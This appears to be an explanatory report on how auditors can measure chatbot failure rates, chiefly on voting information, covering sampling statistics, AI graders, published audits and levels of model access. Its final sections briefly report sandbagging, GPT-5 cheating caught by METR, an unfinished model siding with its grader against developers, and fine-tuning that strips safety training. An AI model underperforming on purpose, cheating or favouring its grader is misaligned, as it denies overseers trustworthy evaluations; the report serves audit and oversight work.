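The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call this bound the rule of three. With 3,000 answers, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, so the auditor needs about 3,000 independent answers with no failures to support "fewer than 1 in 1,000" with 95 per cent confidence. A chatbot that failed 1 time in 1,000 would still pass this test about 1 time in 20, which is a detection risk of 5 per cent in the audit risk model.

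Real tests of voting answers have been smaller. The States United Democracy Center, a US organisation that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI-generated answers in late 2025 and early 2026. Even if a sample of that size came from one chatbot and contained no errors, it could support only the claim that the chatbot gets fewer than about 3 in 1,000 answers wrong.

If the auditor finds one wrong answer, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. These figures come from the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. A common shortcut is to report *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed failure rate. When there are no failures, this gives 0 plus or minus 0, even though the chatbot may still fail on other prompts.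 *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such shortcuts for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. When failures are rare, they can mislead even with thousands, because they also need a reasonable number of failures to be accurate.

One wrong answer in 3,000 does not show that the company's claim is false. The auditor would need at least seven wrong answers to conclude, again with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is above 1 in 1,000. A sample with one to six wrong answers neither supports the claim nor refutes it.

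This means that an honest company can easily fail an audit with a sample of 3,000. A chatbot that fails 1 time in 2,000, half the rate the company claims, would answer 3,000 questions without a mistake only 22 per cent of the time. The auditor could instead collect 19,500 answers and accept up to 12 wrong ones. The same chatbot would then pass about 80 per cent of the time, while one that failed 1 time in 1,000 would still pass only about 5 per cent of the time. The auditor has to fix these numbers in advance, because adding more answers whenever the result falls short would give a bad chatbot repeated chances to pass.

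### Asking the same question again

It's easier to write 300 questions and ask each one ten times than to write 3,000 questions. But ten answers to the same question are not independent evidence. If the chatbot has the wrong deadline for Ohio, it will probably get that question wrong most of the time.

Statisticians measure this with the correlation within a prompt, usually written ρ. At 0, another answer to the same question is as informative as an answer to a new one. At 1, all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong, so nine of them add nothing. The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked out the cost in 1965, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies his formula to AI. With *m* answers per prompt,

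design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ.

For ten answers and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 3,000 answers are then equivalent to about 3,000 ÷ 5.5 = 545 independent ones. With no failures observed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/545, or about 0.55 per cent. The auditor could support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 180, but not that it is below 1 in 1,000.

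This is an approximation, because it treats 545 "effective" answers as if they were real independent ones. The auditor also has to get the correlation from another source, because a sample with no wrong answers contains no information about how failures cluster. In the worst case, a correlation of 1, the 3,000 answers are equivalent to 300 independent ones and the bound is 1 per cent.

Published measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is not too pessimistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.71 on questions that required finding and combining facts from several documents. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. At that median, the bound in the voting example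 would be about 0.77 per cent. But models failed these tasks far more often than the voting claim allows, so the figures are only a rough guide.

Translations and rewordings can cause the same problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analysed a test that asked models 250 mathematics questions in several languages, for a total of 2,500. Allowing for the links between translations almost doubled the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same correction tripled it. An auditor who wrote 3,000 voting questions about 300 facts of election law could expect a similar increase, even if no two questions were worded the same way.

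The uncertainty of an estimated failure rate has one part that comes from which prompts the auditor happened to draw and another that comes from the randomness of each answer:

variance = *B*/*n* + *W*/(*n* × *m*)

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *m* the number of answers to each, *B* the variance between prompts and *W* the variance between answers to the same prompt. More prompts reduce both parts, but more repeats reduce only the second. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, with a budget of 400 answers and a *B* five times as large as *W*, asking 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68 per cent smaller than asking 10 questions 40 times each. In Zhou and colleagues' data, unlimited repeats would have narrowed a model's confidence interval by at most 23 per cent. To test the voting claim, the auditor should therefore ask 3,000 different questions once each.

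Repeats are useful when the auditor wants to know about particular questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US government's standards institute, NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Election officials, for example, might want to know how reliably the chatbot gives the registration deadline in each of the 50 states. A test that asks about every state leaves no questions unsampled, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from variation in the answers to each question.

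A few repeats are enough to learn how a model usually responds. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested when the model Llama 3.1 8B refuses requests and found that a single answer matched the majority of 20 answers for 92.5 per cent of prompts. Detecting occasional failures takes many more repeats. A prompt that fails 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten trials in a row. The auditor needs 59 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Running 59 trials for each of the 50 states would require 2,950 answers, about as many as the main sample.

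*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much testing a single answer to each prompt can miss. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Current models are also inconsistent on ordinary questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reliability test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its low effort setting was right on 94.9 per cent of attempts, but answered only 90.7 per cent of the questions correctly on all four attempts.

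### When the grader makes mistakes

Grading thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so auditors often use a language model as the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. A grader with 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity sounds good. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, this is what such a grader would do with 100,000 answers:

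| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Right answers | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The grader flags about 1.1 per cent of the answers, eleven times the true failure rate, and only 8 per cent of the flagged answers are real failures. False alarms far outnumber real failures because the grader has many more correct answers to misjudge.

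If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 can correct the result:

true failure rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to AI graders. It estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which contains answers graded by both people and the AI, and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the test and the calibration.

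When failures are this rare, the correction is reliable only if the auditor knows the specificity almost exactly. If the auditor believed it was 99.2 per cent instead of 99.0, the corrected failure rate would be 0.32 per cent, more than three times the true rate. At 98.9 per cent, the corrected rate would be negative. To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to grade about 38,000 right answers, many more than the audit requires. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the calibration set is small. The formula is more useful for common failures, as when a model gets a quarter of its answers wrong.

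In the voting audit, it would be better to have people check every flag. A sample of 3,000 answers would produce about 33 flags, which an election lawyer could review. This review would remove the false alarms but wouldn't find the failures that the grader missed. To estimate how many the grader misses, the auditor can give it answers that are known to be wrong, such as real answers with the deadline changed. If the grader catches 90 per cent of them, the upper bound after no confirmed failures becomes 3/(0.9 × *n*), and the auditor needs about 3,330 answers instead of 3,000 for the same bound. The planted errors must resemble the chatbot's own, however, because a grader may flag an absurd date but miss last year's deadline.

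Running the grader several times adds little information because it tends to repeat its mistakes, just as the chatbot does. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, ten ratings from the same AI grader were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

Voting rules differ by state, county and even precinct, as States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out. A simple random sample of 3,000 questions may contain only a handful from a small state. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the population into groups, called strata, samples each one separately, and can take extra answers where failures are likely or would do the most harm. To get the overall failure rate, the auditor then weights each group's rate by its share of real questions:

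overall rate = sum of (share of group × failure rate in group)

Take an auditor who suspects that the chatbot gives poor answers to students and people who have recently moved, and so samples them heavily. The results are invented:

| Group | Share of real questions | Answers sampled | Wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and recent movers | 5% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Everyone else | 95% | 2,000 | 1 | 0.05% |

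Without weights, the failure rate would be 21 out of 3,000, or 0.7 per cent. The weighted rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.05%, or about 0.15 per cent. This is above the company's limit, but it is too uncertain to refute the claim, because a single wrong answer in the large group accounts for almost a third of the rate. The finding that one in 50 students and movers got wrong instructions is much firmer, and it may matter more to election officials than whether the overall claim is true.

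Only the company's logs show what share of voting questions come from students, so an outside auditor would have to estimate the shares used as weights and report how the result changes under different assumptions. Hostile prompts can't be weighted this way unless the auditor knows how often people send them.

Software can take the idea further by learning which prompts tend to cause failures, sampling those more often, and giving each failure less weight to compensate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used this approach on models with almost perfect scores. It estimated failure rates between 0.1 and 0.01 per cent, with a standard error of about 1 per cent of the rate. Among models that were all more than 99.9 per cent accurate, some failed up to 2.4 times as often as others. The paper used question templates, which generate variations with known probabilities. An auditor of the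 voting chatbot wouldn't know the probabilities of voters' questions, and so would again need the logs.

### Rare failures at scale

If a chatbot gives a million answers about voting a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 wrong answers a day, or about 30,000 in the month before an election. At a rate of 1 in a million, it would still give an average of one wrong answer a day. For more dangerous failures, such as helping someone make a weapon, one a day could be far too many.

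Plain sampling requires impractically many answers to measure rates this low. By the rule of three, the auditor would need three million answers without a failure to support the claim that fewer than 1 in a million answers fail. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such failures from much smaller tests. Instead of recording only whether a prompt produced a bad answer, they measured the probability *p* that it would. This is informative even if every answer in the test was harmless. They then turned each probability into a score,

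score = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises as *p* rises. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score increases. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. To forecast the riskiest of 90,000 prompts, they read off the score that only 1 prompt in 90,000 should exceed.

They tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability for any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of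 cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

A factor of ten is a wide margin for an audit opinion, since the worst prompt could fail 2 per cent of the time or 20 per cent. The result also depends heavily on which ten prompts happened to score highest, and the method assumes that future prompts will be like those in the test. A court ruling that changed what voters ask about would break that assumption. In most of the experiments, the researchers also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model can express the same information in many ways. To estimate the chance of any useful instructions, they had to sample at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 prompts. An auditor could use such a forecast to decide where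 to test further, but not to certify that a failure rate is below a limit.

More recent methods try to make rare failures easier to observe. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how probable it was in the original model compared with the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But an auditor needs access to the model's internals to do this.

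*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only prompts and answers. It estimates the probability of a rare event from a series of more common ones. If the auditor finds the worst tenth of answers, searches among similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and does so once more, the final group has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers. The method suits length because an answer can be somewhat too long, but it has no intermediate steps to follow when an answer is either right or wrong, as with a registration deadline. Software assembled the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results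 as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### The average and the worst prompt

A chatbot can have a low average failure rate and still fail often on some prompts. Suppose voters in one county ask 1 in 2,000 of all voting questions, and the chatbot always gives them the wrong closing time for the polls. If all its other answers are right, its failure rate is 0.05 per cent, half of what the company's claim allows. At a million answers a day, it would misinform 500 people in that county every day. A random sample of 3,000 questions would have a 22 per cent chance of including none from that county, and would otherwise usually include only one or two.

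The auditor can reduce this risk by testing every county's closing time separately, but that works only for problems someone has thought of. A random sample can give an upper estimate of how common bad prompts are. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts included none that always fail, the auditor could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that such prompts make up less than about 0.1 per cent of real use. But the sample could not show how badly the chatbot responds to those prompts.

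Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A question that passed 59 trials in one wording may therefore fail often in another. Someone who wants false instructions can also keep rewording the question until one version works, so the average failure rate for ordinary users does not apply to them.

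To study the worst case, the auditor has to search for failures, and should report the result separately from the failure rate. The auditor might write, "In a week, two testers tried 5,000 prompts and got the chatbot to give a false closing time with 12 of them." This result doesn't put an upper limit on the danger, because more skilled testers might have found a prompt that produces a false closing time every time.

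## What outside audits of chatbot answers have found

An auditor needs thousands of answers to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong, but a few hundred are enough to show that a chatbot gets one in ten wrong. Several outside groups have found failure rates at least that high, using only access that anyone can get. Much of their work concerns news and elections, where graders can check answers against published reporting or the law.

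### News answers from four assistants

One of the largest of these audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages in May and June 2025. They all asked the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Journalists graded 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them.

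The journalists looked for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion, and the separation of fact from opinion. They rated an inaccuracy as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Overall, 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers. These included links that didn't support the claim and answers with no links at all. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20 per cent of answers.

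Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 per cent of their answers, so the overall ranking is a poor guide to which one gets the facts right.

The 30 questions came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences, so they resemble what people ask. But the testers began each one with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", to see how assistants treat the broadcasters' own reporting. Few ordinary users would add this, and it may have affected the answers. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that the trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity, asked by the Belgian broadcaster VRT, named the European Union. The assistant and the language also differed, so the effect of the request is unclear. The test also differed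 from everyday use because many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from reading their websites and lifted the blocks for the test.

The reliability of the result depends more on the number of questions than on the number of answers. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems, compared with 48 per cent of answers about the trade war. A different set of 30 questions could therefore have produced a very different overall rate. The finding that significant problems are common is still well supported, because the lowest rate any broadcaster reported was 26 per cent.

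The highest figure was 67 per cent. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that some of this variation probably comes from how strictly the journalists graded. All the journalists received the same instructions and examples, and project teams rechecked every significant problem. The rechecking removes false alarms but does little to find problems the journalists missed. The report gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed on the same answer. The journalists also worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for readers.

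The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's own samples, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in that test to 37 per cent in the later one. The share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31 to 25 per cent, but that drop could be chance, since one round had 362 answers and the other 237. The BBC also changed the questions between rounds and switched from paid to free versions of three assistants, so the comparison can't show whether the models themselves improved.

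The testers recorded the model behind ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and Gemini (2.5 Flash), but could record only "default" for Copilot and Perplexity. By the time the results came out in October 2025, ChatGPT's default model had changed to GPT-5. The EBU was still citing the 45 per cent figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The figure describes the assistants of mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those available a year later.

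### Repeated questions to Microsoft's chatbot

Each broadcaster put each question to each assistant only once. An older audit shows what a single attempt can miss. For *Generative AI and elections* (2023), the European non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, now called Copilot, before the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, all held in October 2023. They wrote the questions with academics and local journalists. They then used automated browsers with German and Swiss internet addresses to put them to the public website, with its default settings and no user history.

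The researchers prepared 3,515 prompts but collected answers to only 867, because Microsoft's CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out automated software, kept interrupting them. They graded 1,374 of the resulting conversations in German, English and French. The chatbot made a factual error in 31 per cent of these, evaded the question in 39 per cent and answered accurately in the other 30 per cent.

The auditors asked some questions many times. They asked 13 times, in German, which candidates were running in Hesse, and the chatbot was right about a fifth of the time. On 21 August, it named two politicians who were no longer the candidates. It gave the right names three days later, but was wrong again a week after that. Someone who asked only on 24 August would have concluded that the chatbot could handle the question. The auditors also asked 27 times, in German, who would be elected to Switzerland's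 government. The chatbot answered accurately 11 times, evaded the question 3 times and made errors 13 times.

The error rate barely changed as the elections approached, which suggests that a lack of published information didn't cause the errors. But the researchers ran the repeats on different days, so they couldn't separate random variation from changes in search results or in the software. They knew Bing Chat used GPT-4, but Microsoft had not explained in detail how the model and the search engine worked together.

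The overall error rate is less reliable than the results for repeated questions. One coder judged each answer, and a second joined only when the first was unsure. Nine frequently repeated questions supplied about 27 per cent of the graded answers, so the overall rate depends heavily on how the chatbot answered them.

Microsoft replied that it had made significant improvements and corrected some answers. It also recommended the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, although the website still opened in "Balanced" mode. To test the corrections, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics repeated the six prompts they had shown Microsoft and added 14 they had withheld. Comparing the two sets is a good way to learn whether a company has fixed the product or only the published examples.

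The chatbot now reported opinion polls more accurately. It also stopped recommending extremist channels on the messaging app Telegram, apparently because it refused all such questions. But it still invented corruption scandals about candidates in two of three attempts. The researchers concluded that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling" to fix the problem, which is a strong conclusion to draw from so few prompts.

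Publishing early results can also complicate later tests. When the researchers asked about corruption again in the retest, the chatbot repeatedly cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about the chatbot's errors. A chatbot that searches the web can find a published audit, so its answers may change for reasons other than a fix.

### Voting answers before the 2026 midterms

The most detailed 2026 audit of chatbot answers about voting is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group. It tested six models on the voting rules of ten US states. For each state, the researchers wrote 15 ordinary questions, with advice from current and former election officials, and 5 leading questions about false or disputed claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, which gave 2,400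 answers.

Before grading the answers to the ordinary questions, the researchers compiled a full correct answer to each question from official sources. An AI model flagged possible problems, and seven analysts decided the grades. In English, 71 per cent of the answers were accurate and complete, and 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. Most of the rest were essentially correct but omitted something a voter could need, such as a deadline. In Spanish, only 55 per cent were accurate and complete, and 18 per cent were outdated or wrong. Some errors were basic, such as Meta's Muse Spark twice giving election day as 4 November instead of 3 November.

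The models did better on the leading questions, rejecting the false or misleading claim in 91 per cent of English answers. de la Fuente and colleagues suggest that journalists have already debunked many such claims, giving the models plenty to draw on. A recent change to a state's absentee ballot rules gets far less coverage.

The audit also shows that an error can depend on how a question is asked. Utah asks voters to write four digits from an identity document on a mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Three broader questions about voting by mail produced 36 answers, of which 9 mentioned the digits and only 4 explained the signature check. An auditor who tested only the direct question would have thought that the models usually described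 this rule correctly.

Comparing models can suggest the cause of an error. Five of the six models gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters to fix a problem with their signature, and no model was fully accurate on more than 70 per cent of Arizona questions. The researchers infer that up-to-date information was hard to find. In Ohio, full accuracy ranged from 30 to 83 per cent, which suggests that the information was available and some models used it better. Outsiders can draw such inferences from answers alone, but only the companies could confirm them.

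GPT-5.5 had the best English results, with 89 per cent of answers fully accurate, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84 per cent. The gap is 8 answers out of 150, so a second run could reverse the order. The other four models scored between 61 and 66 per cent, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

de la Fuente and colleagues recorded each model's name, the month, the simulated location and whether the model searched the web. They reached five of the models through an API rather than the apps that voters use. Google had already objected to this approach in an earlier audit. As AlgorithmWatch's *In the run-up to the German federal state elections* reports, the company said that answers obtained through the API could not be reproduced in its app, where Gemini blocked election questions as intended. The objection is fair, but auditors can answer it by repeating some of the questions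 in the app.

The ten states are also not typical, because the researchers chose them partly for recent rule changes and past disputes. Analysts graded 300 answers a second time to check consistency, but the description of the method doesn't give the agreement rate.

### Results from 0 to 90 per cent

Other audits of election answers from about the same time produced very different results. States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google AI twice. Their error rates were 8.2 and 6.9 per cent in late 2025, and both were zero in early 2026. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, found factual errors in nearly 36 per cent of election answers from four chatbots. Forum AI counted 90 per cent of the answers as failures on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

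Forum AI's two figures describe the same answers, so they differ only because the criteria differ. The zero from States United Democracy Center covers only verifiable factual errors, not omissions, and many of the answers left out things voters needed. States United also asked about common matters such as registration and election dates, whereas more than half of the ordinary questions from de la Fuente and colleagues concerned the particular rules of one state.

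Chatbots' rankings may be more consistent across audits than their error rates. In October 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots on behalf of the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. The June audit, which used different graders and questions, also found that the OpenAI model did much better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

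OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the October study. Anthropic also asked to see the data behind Forum AI's report, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The request is reasonable because a company can't check an error rate without the questions, answers and grades. De la Fuente and colleagues offer their data to researchers on request.

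### What outsiders could establish

The three audits with the fullest public methods made different compromises:

| | EBU and BBC | AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics | de la Fuente and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Audience searches, with a request added | Workshop with academics and journalists | Written with advice from election officials |
| Route | Free public versions | Public website | API for five models, app for one |
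| Repeats | One per broadcaster | Many for some questions | None |
| Model recorded | Two of four assistants | GPT-4, no exact version | All six |
| Check on graders | Significant problems rechecked | Second coder if the first was unsure | 300 answers graded again |
| Comparison over time | Earlier BBC round | Small retest after Microsoft's changes | None |

Without the companies' logs, none of these audits could estimate the failure rate in real use, but outsiders can still refute a strong claim about it. Suppose the voting chatbot would fail on 12 per cent of the June audit's questions, as the average model did. Even if only 1 in 20 real questions were as hard as those, and the chatbot answered all the others perfectly, its failure rate would be 0.05 × 12 per cent, or 0.6 per cent. That is six times the limit of 1 in 1,000 that its maker claims. The company could dispute the assumed share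 of hard questions, but it would have to publish figures from its logs to do so convincingly.

Outsiders find it harder to show that a result still holds. In January 2024, about 40 local election officials, AI experts and journalists judged more than half of 130 answers from five models to be inaccurate. Proof News journalists asked the same questions again in mid-March and found no improvement, according to *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*. States United Democracy Center, however, saw errors disappear between its two rounds. Without a second test, nobody outside the companies could have known whether the errors persisted. Each round takes a lot of human work, and the EBU and BBC say that evaluations need to become faster and more frequent to keep up with new models.

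## What each level of access lets an auditor establish

An auditor who can use only the public website can show that a chatbot gets many voting questions wrong. The auditor needs the company's help to confirm that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its answers to real voters are wrong, or to find out where an error came from. The company can give access to an interface with adjustable settings, a version of the model without some safeguards, the model's internal workings, documents and logs, or staff who can answer questions. Each lets the auditor check different claims, and the deepest access isn't always the most useful for a particular claim.

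### The case against relying on answers alone

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors deeper access. At the time, outside auditors of leading models mostly had black-box access, so they could only send prompts and read answers. The paper argues that a limited number of prompts can't rule out a failure, and that the results depend heavily on which prompts the auditors think of. Auditors with black-box access also can't see the system's separate parts. If the voting chatbot declines a question, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer.

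White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's weights and internal workings. Casper and colleagues also call for "outside-the-box" access to code, training data, documents and the results of the company's own tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access, which it describes as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that the results faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice. Both positions can be right, depending on the claim being checked. The voting claim is about the model's answers, so an auditor could check it better with only the answers than with only the weights.

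Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make the argument more specific in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which separates access to the model from information about it and from the time evaluators get. Evaluators often get very little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Other researchers have tried out deep access in practice to see what auditors can find with it and how to prevent leaks.

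### The product, the interface and the safeguards

An auditor with access only to the public product can check a claim such as "the chatbot gives the right registration deadline for every state" by asking about each state many times. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users may also notice behaviour that doesn't emerge in controlled tests. The auditor can't measure the failure rate in real use, however, because they don't know what people ask.

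An API lets the auditor adjust settings and, for some models, read the probabilities of the next words. In the earlier example, the wrong registration date, 15 October, had a probability of 2 per cent. The auditor would need to collect about 149 ordinary answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. With access to the probabilities, the auditor can supply the start of the answer, "You must register by October", and read the 2 per cent from a single request. The auditor can then check the claim that the model almost never gives the wrong date a higher probability than the right one, at least for that wording. The auditor still cannot use the API to establish whether voters get the same result in the app.

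Some companies also give evaluators a model without its usual safeguards. They may switch off the filters or provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An auditor could then send the voting chatbot 1,000 requests for a fake notice with a false closing time, once with the filter off and once with it on. If the chatbot writes 400 notices without the filter and 12 with it, the filter stops 97 per cent of them. The auditor can check the company's claims about its filter against this result, which is better evidence about control risk than a description of how the filter works.

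Even with safeguards removed, tests can't prove that a model lacks an ability. The testers may not have asked in the right way, or the model may be "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). Evaluators can reduce this doubt by reading the model's raw reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, used another AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" further increased METR's confidence, but this evidence depends on the company's word.

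### Weights and internal workings

White-box access lets an auditor see a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its activations, the values it computes when it runs. The auditor can then calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a bad answer, which is a more direct way to search for failures than rewording questions and trying again. Casper and colleagues note that such searches can find strings of apparent gibberish that make a model misbehave and that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of.

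The auditor can also retrain the model. In research that Casper and colleagues cite, retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. If the chatbot company lets customers adapt its model, an auditor with this access can test the claim that an adapted model will still refuse to write fake election notices. Diakopoulos likewise says that access to weights helps in assessing the strength of a model's guardrails.

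Activations, the model's internal state, could help auditors check whether the chatbot treats voters differently by party. Casper and colleagues suggest testing whether a classifier, a simple program that sorts items into groups, can identify users' politics from the activations. If it can't, the model probably doesn't represent that information in a form it could use, which would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than a set of matching answers. A classifier that succeeds would prove little, because a model may represent that someone is a Democrat and still give everybody the same deadline.

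Even with access to a model's internals, an auditor cannot establish that it has no hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blinded exercise in which one team prepared ten models and another tried to identify deliberate underperformance. The exercise revealed weaknesses in the detection methods, but ten models and one auditing team were too few to show how often those methods succeed. Several of the promising techniques were tried only afterwards, when the answers were known. The weights also contain no record of what voters ask, so the failure rate in real use remains unknown.

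### Training data, documents and logs

An auditor who can search the training data can check the chatbot company's claim that it has not trained its model on the auditor's test questions. Access to data can also reveal problems that the developers missed, as when researchers found hateful and child-abuse content in widely used training datasets. But companies vary widely in how much they disclose about their data. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between a list of excluded topics, figures for the share of sensitive material, and controlled searches of the data itself. Only controlled searches would let the auditor look for a particular question.

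Documents such as test reports and release records let the auditor check whether the company published a fair selection of its results. They don't show whether staff follow the company's procedures. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says documentation describes how safeguards are designed to work rather than how they work in practice.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Apollo Research proposed giving assessors access to unfinished versions of a model, the training data, and records of how the developer reacted to warning signs. Apollo's concern is that deceptive behaviour might appear during training and then disappear from view before release. Some evidence suggests that unfinished versions differ in important ways. Apollo tested versions from one OpenAI training run in a scenario about breaking a promise. A late version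 sided with the software that graded it, against the developer's preferences, 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier version. The test involved extra training by Apollo and a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe a released product.

Usage logs are the most useful source for the voting claim, because an auditor can estimate October's failure rate from a random sample of that month's answers, though not the rate for November.

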